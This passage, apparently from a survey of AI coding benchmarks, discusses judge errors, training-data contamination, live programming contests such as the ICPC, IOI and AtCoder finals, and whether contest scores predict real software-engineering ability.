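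The error formula in the previous section explains why the models' order is so stable. If a judge makes errors at the same rates for every model, and accepts correct programs more often than wrong ones, a model with a higher true pass rate always gets a higher score. The order can change only if the judge's error rates differ between models. The old tests accepted 8.9% of Gemini's wrong programs and 7.3% of GPT-5 Mini's. Less than a quarter of each model's programs were wrong, so this difference affected the scores by only about 0.4 points.

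On a hard tier, the same kind of difference could matter much more. Suppose two models each get 90% of their programs wrong, and weak tests accept 10% of one model's wrong programs but only 5% of the other's. The first model would gain an unearned lead of 4.5 percentage points, which could easily decide the ranking.

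## Unseen problems and live contests

Even a perfect judge will accept a program that a model has memorised. A benchmark is contaminated when a problem or its solution is in the model's training data or turns up in a search during the test. The model's score can then be correct for the benchmark's problems but a poor guide to how it would do on new ones.

### How a model can already know a problem

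If Codeforces had used Best Run, the problem about a shop's profits, in a contest in December 2024, thousands of accepted programs and an official explanation would have been online within a day. Any model trained on web pages from 2025 could have learned from them.

A model whose training data predates these pages could still find them during the test if it had web search. Zheng and colleagues criticise LiveCodeBench for not preventing this, even when its problems are newer than the model.

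A model may also know the problem in a different form. The task in Best Run is the maximum-subarray problem, which computer science courses have taught for decades, so a model would know the running-total method even though no textbook mentions the shop in Best Run. Release dates don't reveal this, because a near-copy of an old problem counts as new on the day it appears.

Baggio and colleagues' system found a related problem for about half of its test problems, though a related problem may share only a technique with the original. Contest organisers try to keep close copies out. Zheng and colleagues report that Codeforces testers, who typically rank in the top 1% of users, check that each problem is original. The testers can reject a copy only if they know or find the earlier problem.

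How much a near-copy of an old problem matters depends on the purpose of the test. The comparison with human contestants is still fair, because they also prepare by solving old problems and reuse familiar techniques, but the score is weaker evidence that the model can come up with new ideas. Zheng and colleagues attribute models' strength on segment trees and similar topics partly to training data that contains the standard code word for word.

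### Date windows and how they age

LiveCodeBench's release dates let evaluators leave out problems that appeared before a model's cutoff, the date at which its training data ends.

Whether a model could have seen a problem in training depends on the model's training cutoff. Zheng and colleagues list the cutoffs of the models they tested, and a version of Best Run from December 2024 would fall after some of those cutoffs but not all.

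| Model | Cutoff | Best Run, released December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | September 2023 | unseen |
| o4-mini-high | May 2024 | unseen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | unseen |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | possibly seen |

A model may have trained on problems newer than its stated cutoff, because a company can add them in later stages of training. For models without a stated cutoff, Zheng and colleagues checked that the model was released before the problems appeared. This test is safer for any model, since a released version can't have learned from a problem that didn't exist yet.

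Problem release dates can also reveal contamination. Jain and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Instruct did considerably worse on LeetCode problems released from September 2023 onwards, about when the model came out. GPT-4o did worse on problems from November 2023, shortly after its training data ended. The difference in timing makes this evidence convincing, because if LeetCode's problems had become harder, both models' scores should have dropped in the same month.

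Problems that one model hasn't seen end up in the training data of later models. Suppose a benchmark always uses the same 12 months of problems, and three successive models each solve 50% of the problems they haven't seen and 80% of those they have. If each model has seen more of the problems than the one before, scores will rise even though the models are no better at solving unseen problems.

| When the training data ends | Problems seen | Score |
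|---|---|---|
| Before the 12 months | none | 50% |
| Halfway through | half | 65% |
| After the 12 months | all | 80% |

The third model would appear to be 30 points better than the first, although it is no better at solving new problems.

Something like this may have affected the LiveCodeBench Pro results that Yang, Liu and colleagues published in March 2026. The problems came from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro came out late that year, so both models could have seen all of them. But a model that has seen a problem doesn't necessarily remember its solution, and GPT-5.2 solved only about four of the 30 hard problems.

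Evaluators can move the window forward for each new model, but then the models face different problems, and a newer model might score lower because the latest contests were harder. With a fixed window, every model gets the same problems, but newer models are more likely to have trained on them. Evaluators can compare models on the same recent problems by retesting the old models on each new window, as long as companies still offer those models.

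Zheng and colleagues tried to make LiveCodeBench Pro even fresher by capturing each problem during its contest, before any accepted programs, explanations or discussions were online. This helps most if the models also attempt the problems during the contest. The collection runs to April 25, 2025, and o4-mini was released after it was assembled, so solutions to many of the problems were already public when o4-mini attempted them. The model's May 2024 knowledge cutoff and lack of web access during the test were better protection than the early capture.

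### Why ratings fell in early 2025

Zheng and colleagues also tracked the ratings of o3-mini, o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro through contests from November 2024 to May 2025. All three ratings fell sharply in the later contests. The rating of o4-mini-high fell by about 400 points, while that of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by nearly 600 and ended at around 1400.

Memory of old problems could explain part of Gemini's fall, since its training cutoff of January 2025 lies within the period. The training data of o3-mini ended in September 2023 and that of o4-mini-high in May 2024. If those dates are right, every contest in the period was new to both models, so memory can't explain their falls.

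Zheng and colleagues offer two other explanations. Problem setters may have started writing problems that are hard for AI, to limit cheating, or the style of the contests may have been changing anyway. Either would make several models' ratings fall at the same time, as they did, so we can't tell from the ratings which is right and someone would have to ask the setters.

The mix of contests may also have contributed to the fall. In the same researchers' results by division, o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro each had a rating about 400 points lower in its worst kind of round than in educational rounds. If the last few contests in the period came mostly from the harder divisions, that alone could produce most of the drop.

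Chance could also explain some of the drop, since a model's rating often varies by hundreds of points from one contest to the next. Zheng and colleagues point out that human contestants seldom drop so far, but a person's Codeforces rating moves only part of the way towards each new result, so it understates how badly they did in a single contest.

Cheating could have lowered the models' ratings. If some contestants submitted programs written by a model, more people would have solved the problems that models can solve. Those problems would then have received lower difficulty ratings, and solving them would have raised a model's rating less. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

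In later results, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both did worse on LiveCodeBench Pro's medium problems from the second quarter than on those from the first, although they could have seen problems from either quarter in training. The most likely explanation for the decline is therefore that the later problems were harder for models, whether because the setters intended it, the style drifted or the mix of divisions changed.

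### Live contests

The problems in a live contest are secret until it starts, so they can't be in a model's training data. If the system also has no internet access, it can't search for solutions. Some problems may still be near-copies of old ones, but that helps human contestants too.

| Contest | AI system from | Submissions | Computation disclosed | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
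| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | 20-minute penalty for a rejection | no figure | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Google | 20-minute penalty for a rejection | no figure | 10 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | 50 per problem | no figure | sixth place | first place |
| AtCoder 2026, algorithm final | OpenAI | 5-minute penalty for a rejection | no figure | 8,300 of 8,300 points | 4,300 |
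| IOI 2026 | Nvidia | 50 per problem | up to 760 processors at once | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 |

At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, teams of three students shared one computer for five hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system received the problems in the same PDF format and had the same five hours. According to Willison (2025), an OpenAI researcher confirmed that the system could run code but had no internet access.

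GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems at the ICPC finals, and an experimental model solved the last and hardest after nine submissions. Penalties for rejected programs would not have changed the ranking, because no human team solved all 12. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*.

Google's system, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, competed remotely and started ten minutes after the students. Google DeepMind (2025) reports a combined time of 677 minutes for ten problems, which would have placed the system second among the university teams.

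At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), OpenAI's system came sixth against 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025). It had the same time limit as the contestants and the same limit of 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI used a group of general-purpose models rather than a specially trained model like o1-ioi, its 2024 entry.

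**AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025.** AtCoder invites a small group of the world's best contestants to its finals in Japan, which have two divisions. In the algorithm division, a program is either right or wrong, as in most of the benchmarks above. In the heuristic division, contestants work on a task with no perfect answer, and the best-scoring program wins.

OpenAI entered only the heuristic division in 2025. Its models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The model worked on its own for ten hours and led for much of that time, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, overtook it and won. The model finished second, ahead of the other 11 human finalists.

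OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem that they expected to favour humans, but Psyho told Understanding AI that people would probably have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score.

The algorithm final lasted seven hours and had five problems, which AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists as worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. Contestants learned during the contest whether each program had passed. Total score decided the ranking, and time and wrong attempts only broke ties, so contestants could keep trying a problem without losing points.

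OpenAI's system needed that freedom. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it solved problems A, B and C quickly but was still stuck on D and E after two hours and several failed attempts. It solved D after about three hours and E later, for a full score of 8,300. The runner-up's 4,300 points can only have come from A, B and D, since no human solved C or E.

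Different problems were evidently hard for people and for the system. The system had little trouble with problem C (1,500 points), which none of the 12 human finalists solved, but spent hours on problem D (2,500 points), which at least one of them solved.

Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that in tests on earlier contests the system had usually solved everything in under an hour. The live contest took it far longer, which Minaiev attributes to D and E being much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. Psyho also thought them unusually hard, and the system solved the other three at its normal speed. Difficulty therefore explains the gap better than prior exposure to some of the earlier problems.

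**IOI 2026.** Nvidia's system was based on Ultra-CC and GenCorrect, its method for revising programs using the judge's scores. Ficek and colleagues ran it during the olympiad's two five-hour sessions, before the problems were public. It used the contestants' submission platform, had no internet access and could make one submission a minute, up to 50 per problem. The run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it, so the result isn't in the rankings. The system scored 535.4 out of 600, 37 points more than the best contestant and 174 more than the gold threshold.

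In the last of the five rounds, Nvidia's system produced 1,000 candidate programs per problem instead of 200 and ran them on generated inputs to choose the final ten submissions. To produce that many in time, Nvidia compressed the model by storing its numbers less precisely, judging that more candidates would help more than better ones. On the 2025 problems, the compressed model earned 52.8% of the points with a single candidate, down from 59.4%, but it ran 3.7 times as fast.

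The two olympiads also offer a check on contamination. Ficek and colleagues kept the 2025 problems out of their training examples, but the base model and the models that generated those examples came out in 2026 and could have been trained on the 2025 problems. If memorization had raised the 2025 score much, the system should have done worse on the 2026 problems. Its standard version averaged 502 points on the 2025 problems and 522 on the 2026 problems, while the gold threshold for humans fell from 438 to 361. The 2026 runs may have used a better-trained model, which could hide a small contamination effect, but a large one is unlikely.

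### What a live win can prove

The systems solved difficult problems that nobody had published, so they can't have relied on memorised solutions to those problems. It is harder to say how strong the systems are in general.

A contest has only a few problems, so even a perfect score leaves the true success rate uncertain. By the same reasoning as for a score of zero, a system that solves five out of five could have a true success rate as low as about 55% on problems of that kind, and one that solves 12 out of 12 could have a rate as low as about 78%. The comparison with people is more secure, at least at AtCoder, where OpenAI's system scored almost twice as many points as the best of 12 elite finalists on the same problems.

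A live contest also allows only one run, so luck can affect the score. Of the three companies, we can tell how much luck mattered only for Nvidia, because Ficek and colleagues ran the standard version of its system five more times after the olympiad. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7. The lowest would have been three points short of the best human, so Nvidia's system was likely, but not certain, to finish first. Its live score was about 14 points above the average, which is too small a difference, given that range, to show that the special adaptations helped.

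The largest gap in the published accounts is the amount of computation used. Minaiev described OpenAI's AtCoder system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small program around it that lets it use more computation during the contest. The Decoder doesn't report how much more. GPT-5.6 shouldn't be expected to do as well when asked for a single program, and we can't tell how much worse it would do. Samadi and colleagues similarly complain that the methods behind gold-medal claims at the IOI are often undisclosed.

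Nvidia disclosed more, but still only the peak number of processors. If all 760 had run for the full ten hours, the total would have been 7,600 processor-hours. The real figure was probably much lower. Generating up to 1,800 candidates for each of six problems, at about 84,000 tokens per candidate and about 737 tokens per second from each processor, would have taken roughly 340 processor-hours. That is still far more computing than a contestant can do on one computer, and Ficek and colleagues say that this is not a comparison with equal resources. The result shows that the whole system beat the best contestant within the same time and submission limits.

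OpenAI also sponsored the AtCoder finals in which it competed, which is a good reason to ask whether the contest favoured its system. The choice of problems suggests the opposite, since the organisers picked a heuristic task to suit humans, and two of the five algorithm problems were exceptionally hard even by AtCoder's standards. The rules are easier to question, because AtCoder's contest page mentions no limit on the system's computation, and a small penalty for wrong attempts suits a contestant that can produce new programs for hours without tiring.

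The AtCoder match had one advantage over most company announcements: the organisers advertised it beforehand, so a defeat would have been as public as the one in 2025. When a company reveals its participation only after a success, readers can't know how many other attempts went badly.

The results are much stronger evidence together than separately, because luck or a favourable choice of problems is very unlikely to explain all of them. OpenAI's systems went from the 49th percentile at the 2024 IOI to sixth place in 2025, and from second place in one AtCoder division to first in both. Nvidia then beat the top IOI contestant with a different model.

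A company could make its next result more informative by publishing the model version, computing budget and submission rules before the contest, then repeating the run several times afterwards with the same settings. The next ICPC World Finals would be a good opportunity to do this. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates as November 15–20, 2026, but ICPC now lists April 4–9, 2027, so there are no 2026 results to compare with OpenAI's perfect score.

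## What contest scores show about programming outside contests

A program that passes a contest's hidden tests shows that its author found a fast enough method for an exactly stated task and coded it without mistakes. Programmers need both skills at work, but most of their tasks take a different form.

Contest judges give no credit for the work involved in fixing a mistake in existing software. Suppose the shop from Best Run already has accounting software with the zero-start mistake, and the owner complains that the figure for January looks wrong. Nobody has stated the task. The programmer has to find the right code among thousands of files, work out that every day in January brought a loss, and change one starting value, none of which requires designing an algorithm. A careful programmer would also check whether the yearly report contains the same mistake, add a test containing only losses,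 and follow the conventions of the surrounding code so that colleagues can maintain it.

### Errors of idea and errors of code

Contests test both the idea behind a solution and the code that implements it, and in 2025 models were not equally good at the two. Zheng and colleagues asked experienced contestants to label the faults in 125 rejected programs by o3-mini and 125 by people with similar ratings.

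| Fault | o3-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm | 87 | 53 |
| Algorithm too slow | 14 | 11 |
| Missed special case | 4 | 9 |
| Logic of the code | 15 | 40 |
| Syntax | 4 | 6 |
| Starting values, indexes, number handling, input and output format | 5 | 18 |

The first three rows count errors in the idea behind a program, of which o3-mini made 105 and the human programmers 73. The other three count errors in the code, of which o3-mini made 24 and the humans 64. A wrong starting value, the fault in the zero-start program, appeared eight times in the human programs and never in o3-mini's.

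The comparison probably makes people's ideas look better than they were. A contestant with no idea how to solve a problem usually submits nothing, so there is no rejected program to label, whereas a model under test normally writes a program for every problem. Of the models' programs, the researchers labelled only o3-mini's, which they found the easiest to read, and they checked only informally that other models fail in the same way.

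### Precise coding or reasoning?

Zheng and colleagues concluded that high scores came largely from "implementation precision and tool augmentation, not superior reasoning". Their error counts support the narrower claim that o3-mini had weaker ideas but cleaner code than people with the same rating.

Other results in the same paper suggest that contest ratings depend on reasoning. DeepSeek V3, which does not reason at length, was rated 557, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, was rated 1442. V3 could already write working code, so most of that gap probably comes from the reasoning. The gain was nearly 1,400 points in combinatorics but among DeepSeek's smallest in game theory, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with reasoning than without it. In mid-2025, longer reasoning helped with derivations much more than with problems that depend on one insight.

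In the same month, *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from medal thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high reached silver level at the IOI and gold level at the ICPC World Finals, which the paper took as a sign that their reasoning rivals that of top human competitors. But these were past contests, so the models could have seen many of the solutions in training.

Later results count against the 2025 conclusion. At the 2026 AtCoder finals, OpenAI's system solved a new problem that none of the 12 human finalists solved, which required an idea that precise coding alone can't supply. The point about tools has held up better. The systems that won live contests could run code, generate many candidate solutions or both, so their results don't show how well a model reasons in a single attempt.

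### ALE-Bench: scores without a right answer

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 problems with no known best answer, taken from AtCoder's heuristic contests. In one problem, the program receives 1,000 delivery orders, chooses 50 and plans a route that visits each pickup before its drop-off, with shorter routes scoring better. There are far too many combinations to check them all, so contestants write programs that search for good routes within two seconds.

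The evaluators run a model's program on hidden inputs and work out where it would have placed in the original contest. They use a method similar to Elo to convert that place into a "performance" score, usually between 0 and 3500, and average the scores over all the problems.

Imajuku and colleagues advise against using AtCoder's own rating for models, because one exceptional contest can raise it too much. In their first results, with a single program per problem, OpenAI's o3 at its high setting averaged 1044, below the human average of 1260, but its AtCoder rating would have been 1456, above the human average of 1414.

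Models did much better when they could revise their programs. ALE-Agent, a system that the Japanese company Sakana AI built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, performed at the level of the top 6.8% of contestants. The company's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* also reports that the agent came 154th and 21st in two live contests in 2025. The agent did well in four-hour contests but struggled in two-week ones.

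In December 2025 a later version won a four-hour contest against 804 people. According to Sakana AI, the agent made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and cost about $1,300. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to fail because solving it required insight gained from experiments. That insight never appeared in the agent's logs. The agent tried a vast number of variations and found a search method that Nochide had not anticipated. A good contest result can therefore come from a skill other than the one the setter meant to test.

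More recent results are higher but harder to compare. On a subset of ten problems, *Organon* (2026) reports an average of 2478.6, about 32% above ALE-Agent's. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes an agent whose program beat the first-place human solution to AHC039, a single problem from 2024. That problem is also unusual, because ALE-Agent's high result on it did not carry over to similar contests (*KAPSO*, 2026).

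People may still have an advantage when they have more time. *When Agents Slow Down* followed agents running GPT-5.6 Sol on one heuristic problem for up to 72 hours. The agents' progress levelled off, while the ten best contestants kept improving for days and overtook them.

### FrontierCS: scores relative to an expert

*FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compares models' programs with an expert's solution instead of a field of contestants. It has 107 problems adapted from programming contests and 49 from computer science research. A program no better than a trivial baseline scores 0, and one that matches the expert's scores 100.

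One problem comes from the 2025 IOI. The program must colour a square grid so that certain pairs of countries share a border and no other pairs do, and a smaller grid is better. If *R* is the side of the grid divided by the number of countries, and the expert's ratio is 1.5, the score is

$$100\times\frac{6-R}{6-1.5},$$

limited to between 0 and 100. For five countries, GPT-5 produced a grid with a side of 15, so *R* was 3 and the score would be about 67.

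In December 2025 the best model on the contest-based problems, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 29.37, while the human experts averaged 95.41. Part of that gap was by design, because reviewers accepted a problem only if the expert's solution was much better than the best model's. The models also had only one attempt and could not run their code.

A packing problem in the benchmark fits the pattern of the 125 rejected programs. GPT-5 tended to store its packing as a list of moves, which made overlaps hard to detect. About 30% of its attempts were invalid, and the rest scored between 20 and 70. When the researchers told it to keep the packing in a two-dimensional grid, nearly 80% of its attempts scored between 80 and 85, which shows that it could write the better program but had not chosen the right representation on its own.

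The second version, *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), moves further from contests. It took the code behind published papers, deleted each paper's main contribution and gave agents five hours to replace it. To pass, an agent had to beat the original code on every measure and every hidden workload. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of the 48 tasks, every other agent passed fewer than half, and 16 tasks went unsolved by any agent. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Opus 5.5 passed 28 tasks, two Gemini 4 models passed 26 each and GPT-6 Astra passed 22. If each agent still had one run per task, a lead of two tasks is weak evidence that one agent is better.

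Some of the successful programs contained good ideas. One task was to let a client look up a database entry without revealing which one. Meta's Muse Wonder used a technique from disk storage to replace a long list of correction values in each reply with two checksums. This shrank the messages far more than any other passing agent managed. The researchers discovered the technique only by reading the code, because all passes count the same, however large the improvement.

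### A higher ceiling on a less stable scale

Scoring by quality delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. ALE-Bench's performance score depends on rank, so a program that narrowly beats every human gets the same score as one that beats them all easily. FrontierCS caps its score at 100, which a program reaches once it matches the expert.

Mang and colleagues plan to replace the expert solutions in FrontierCS with better ones as models catch up. This leaves models more room to improve, but it also changes how programs are scored. If someone found a method for the map problem with a ratio of 1.2, GPT-5's grid would drop from 67 points to 62.5 with the same program. Old and new scores would be comparable only if the evaluators rescored the old programs.

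Hardware matters more too, because a program that searches until its time runs out finds better answers on a faster machine. Imajuku and colleagues specify a standard cloud computer for this reason. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) used different machines and warns against comparing its results with those from other set-ups. On its own machines, simple sampling methods beat an elaborate search system on eight of ten ALE-Bench problems, so a high score is not necessarily due to the method proposed in a paper.

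### FrontierCode: would a maintainer merge it?

FrontierCode is much closer to everyday programming than contest problems are. It is meant to measure whether an open-source project's maintainers would merge a model's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for the second version, spending over 40 hours on each task.

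Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) explains that the prompts leave some requirements unstated, as a colleague's request would. For example, a model may have to fix the same bug in a second place that the prompt doesn't mention, such as the yearly report in the shop's software. The grading criteria cover correct behaviour, sensible design and thoroughness. Some criteria are blocking, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total of the criteria met.

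Claude Opus 5.5 led in October 2026 with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Gemini 4 Argon with 26.3%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A change can pass every blocking criterion and still lose points, so the score is not the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge. The standard is also stricter than ordinary practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally adopted, and reviewers often found subtle faults in those originals.

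Opus 5.5 and Astra had nearly all their programs for LeetCode's Hard problems accepted in *PerfArena*. Their lower scores on FrontierCode show that models can do almost perfectly on standard contest problems and still fail often on other programming tasks. The two tests measure different things, so the gap doesn't mean the models are half as good at engineering as at contest problems.

### Do contest and engineering scores rise together?

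The best way to find out whether contest scores predict performance on other programming work would be to test many models on both under the same conditions. The models would have to be of similar age, because newer ones tend to be better at everything. A sample ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5.2 would show a strong correlation between almost any two benchmarks.

FrontierCS tested eight models from 2025 on both contest-based and research problems. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two sets is about 0.71 when calculated from averages over five attempts, but only 0.38 when calculated from first attempts alone. Eight models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and the research problems are not typical software engineering.

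Claude is the clearest exception. Mang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote programs that ran properly but did no better than the trivial baseline, and its first attempts on the contest-based problems scored the lowest of any model tested. They link this tendency to write workable code to the Claude models' leading results at the time on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. In Zou and colleagues' olympiad tests, Sonnet 4.5 fully solved only about half as many tasks as the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. Ranking coding assistants by contest scores would have placed it far too low.

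Engineering benchmarks are also imperfect measures of programming outside contests. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified but 80.0% on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% and 69.2%. Many engineering tests also resemble contests. Cognition cites a Terminal-Bench task whose prompt specifies the behaviour, the exclusions and the exact speed required. A high correlation between contest scores and scores on a test like that would be weak evidence that contest scores predict how well a model handles vague requests.

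### General reasoning or a trained skill?

Imajuku and colleagues call earlier contest benchmarks "leading indicators" of reasoning in language models. The best support for this view is that OpenAI's general-purpose models placed far higher at the 2025 IOI than the specially trained o1-ioi had a year earlier.

The opposing argument is that a model may improve at contest problems without improving much at anything else. Software can grade contest programs automatically, so companies can train models on huge numbers of them. After such training, Nvidia's small Nano-CC model passed the gold threshold for the 2025 IOI with the help of GenCorrect. Even a model described as "general-purpose" may have been trained on contest problems.

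A training experiment suggests that the skill transfers only partly. Wizwand's *Computer Science Problem Solving on FrontierCS* lists scores for the open model Qwen3.5-27B after training on different sets of 200 problems.

| Training problems | Average FrontierCS score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.7 |
| HardTests, with pass-or-fail verdicts | 11.2 |
| FrontierSmith, contest problems rewritten to have no known best answer | 19.8 |

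Training on ordinary contest problems improved scores on open-ended ones, but training on the rewritten problems produced more than three times the gain. Some of the gain from ordinary problems may not be transferred skill, since a smaller Qwen model's score rose from about 1.8 to 3.0 when its rewards were random. Most FrontierCS problems also began as contest problems, so they differ less from ordinary contest problems than the shop owner's complaint about January differs from Best Run.
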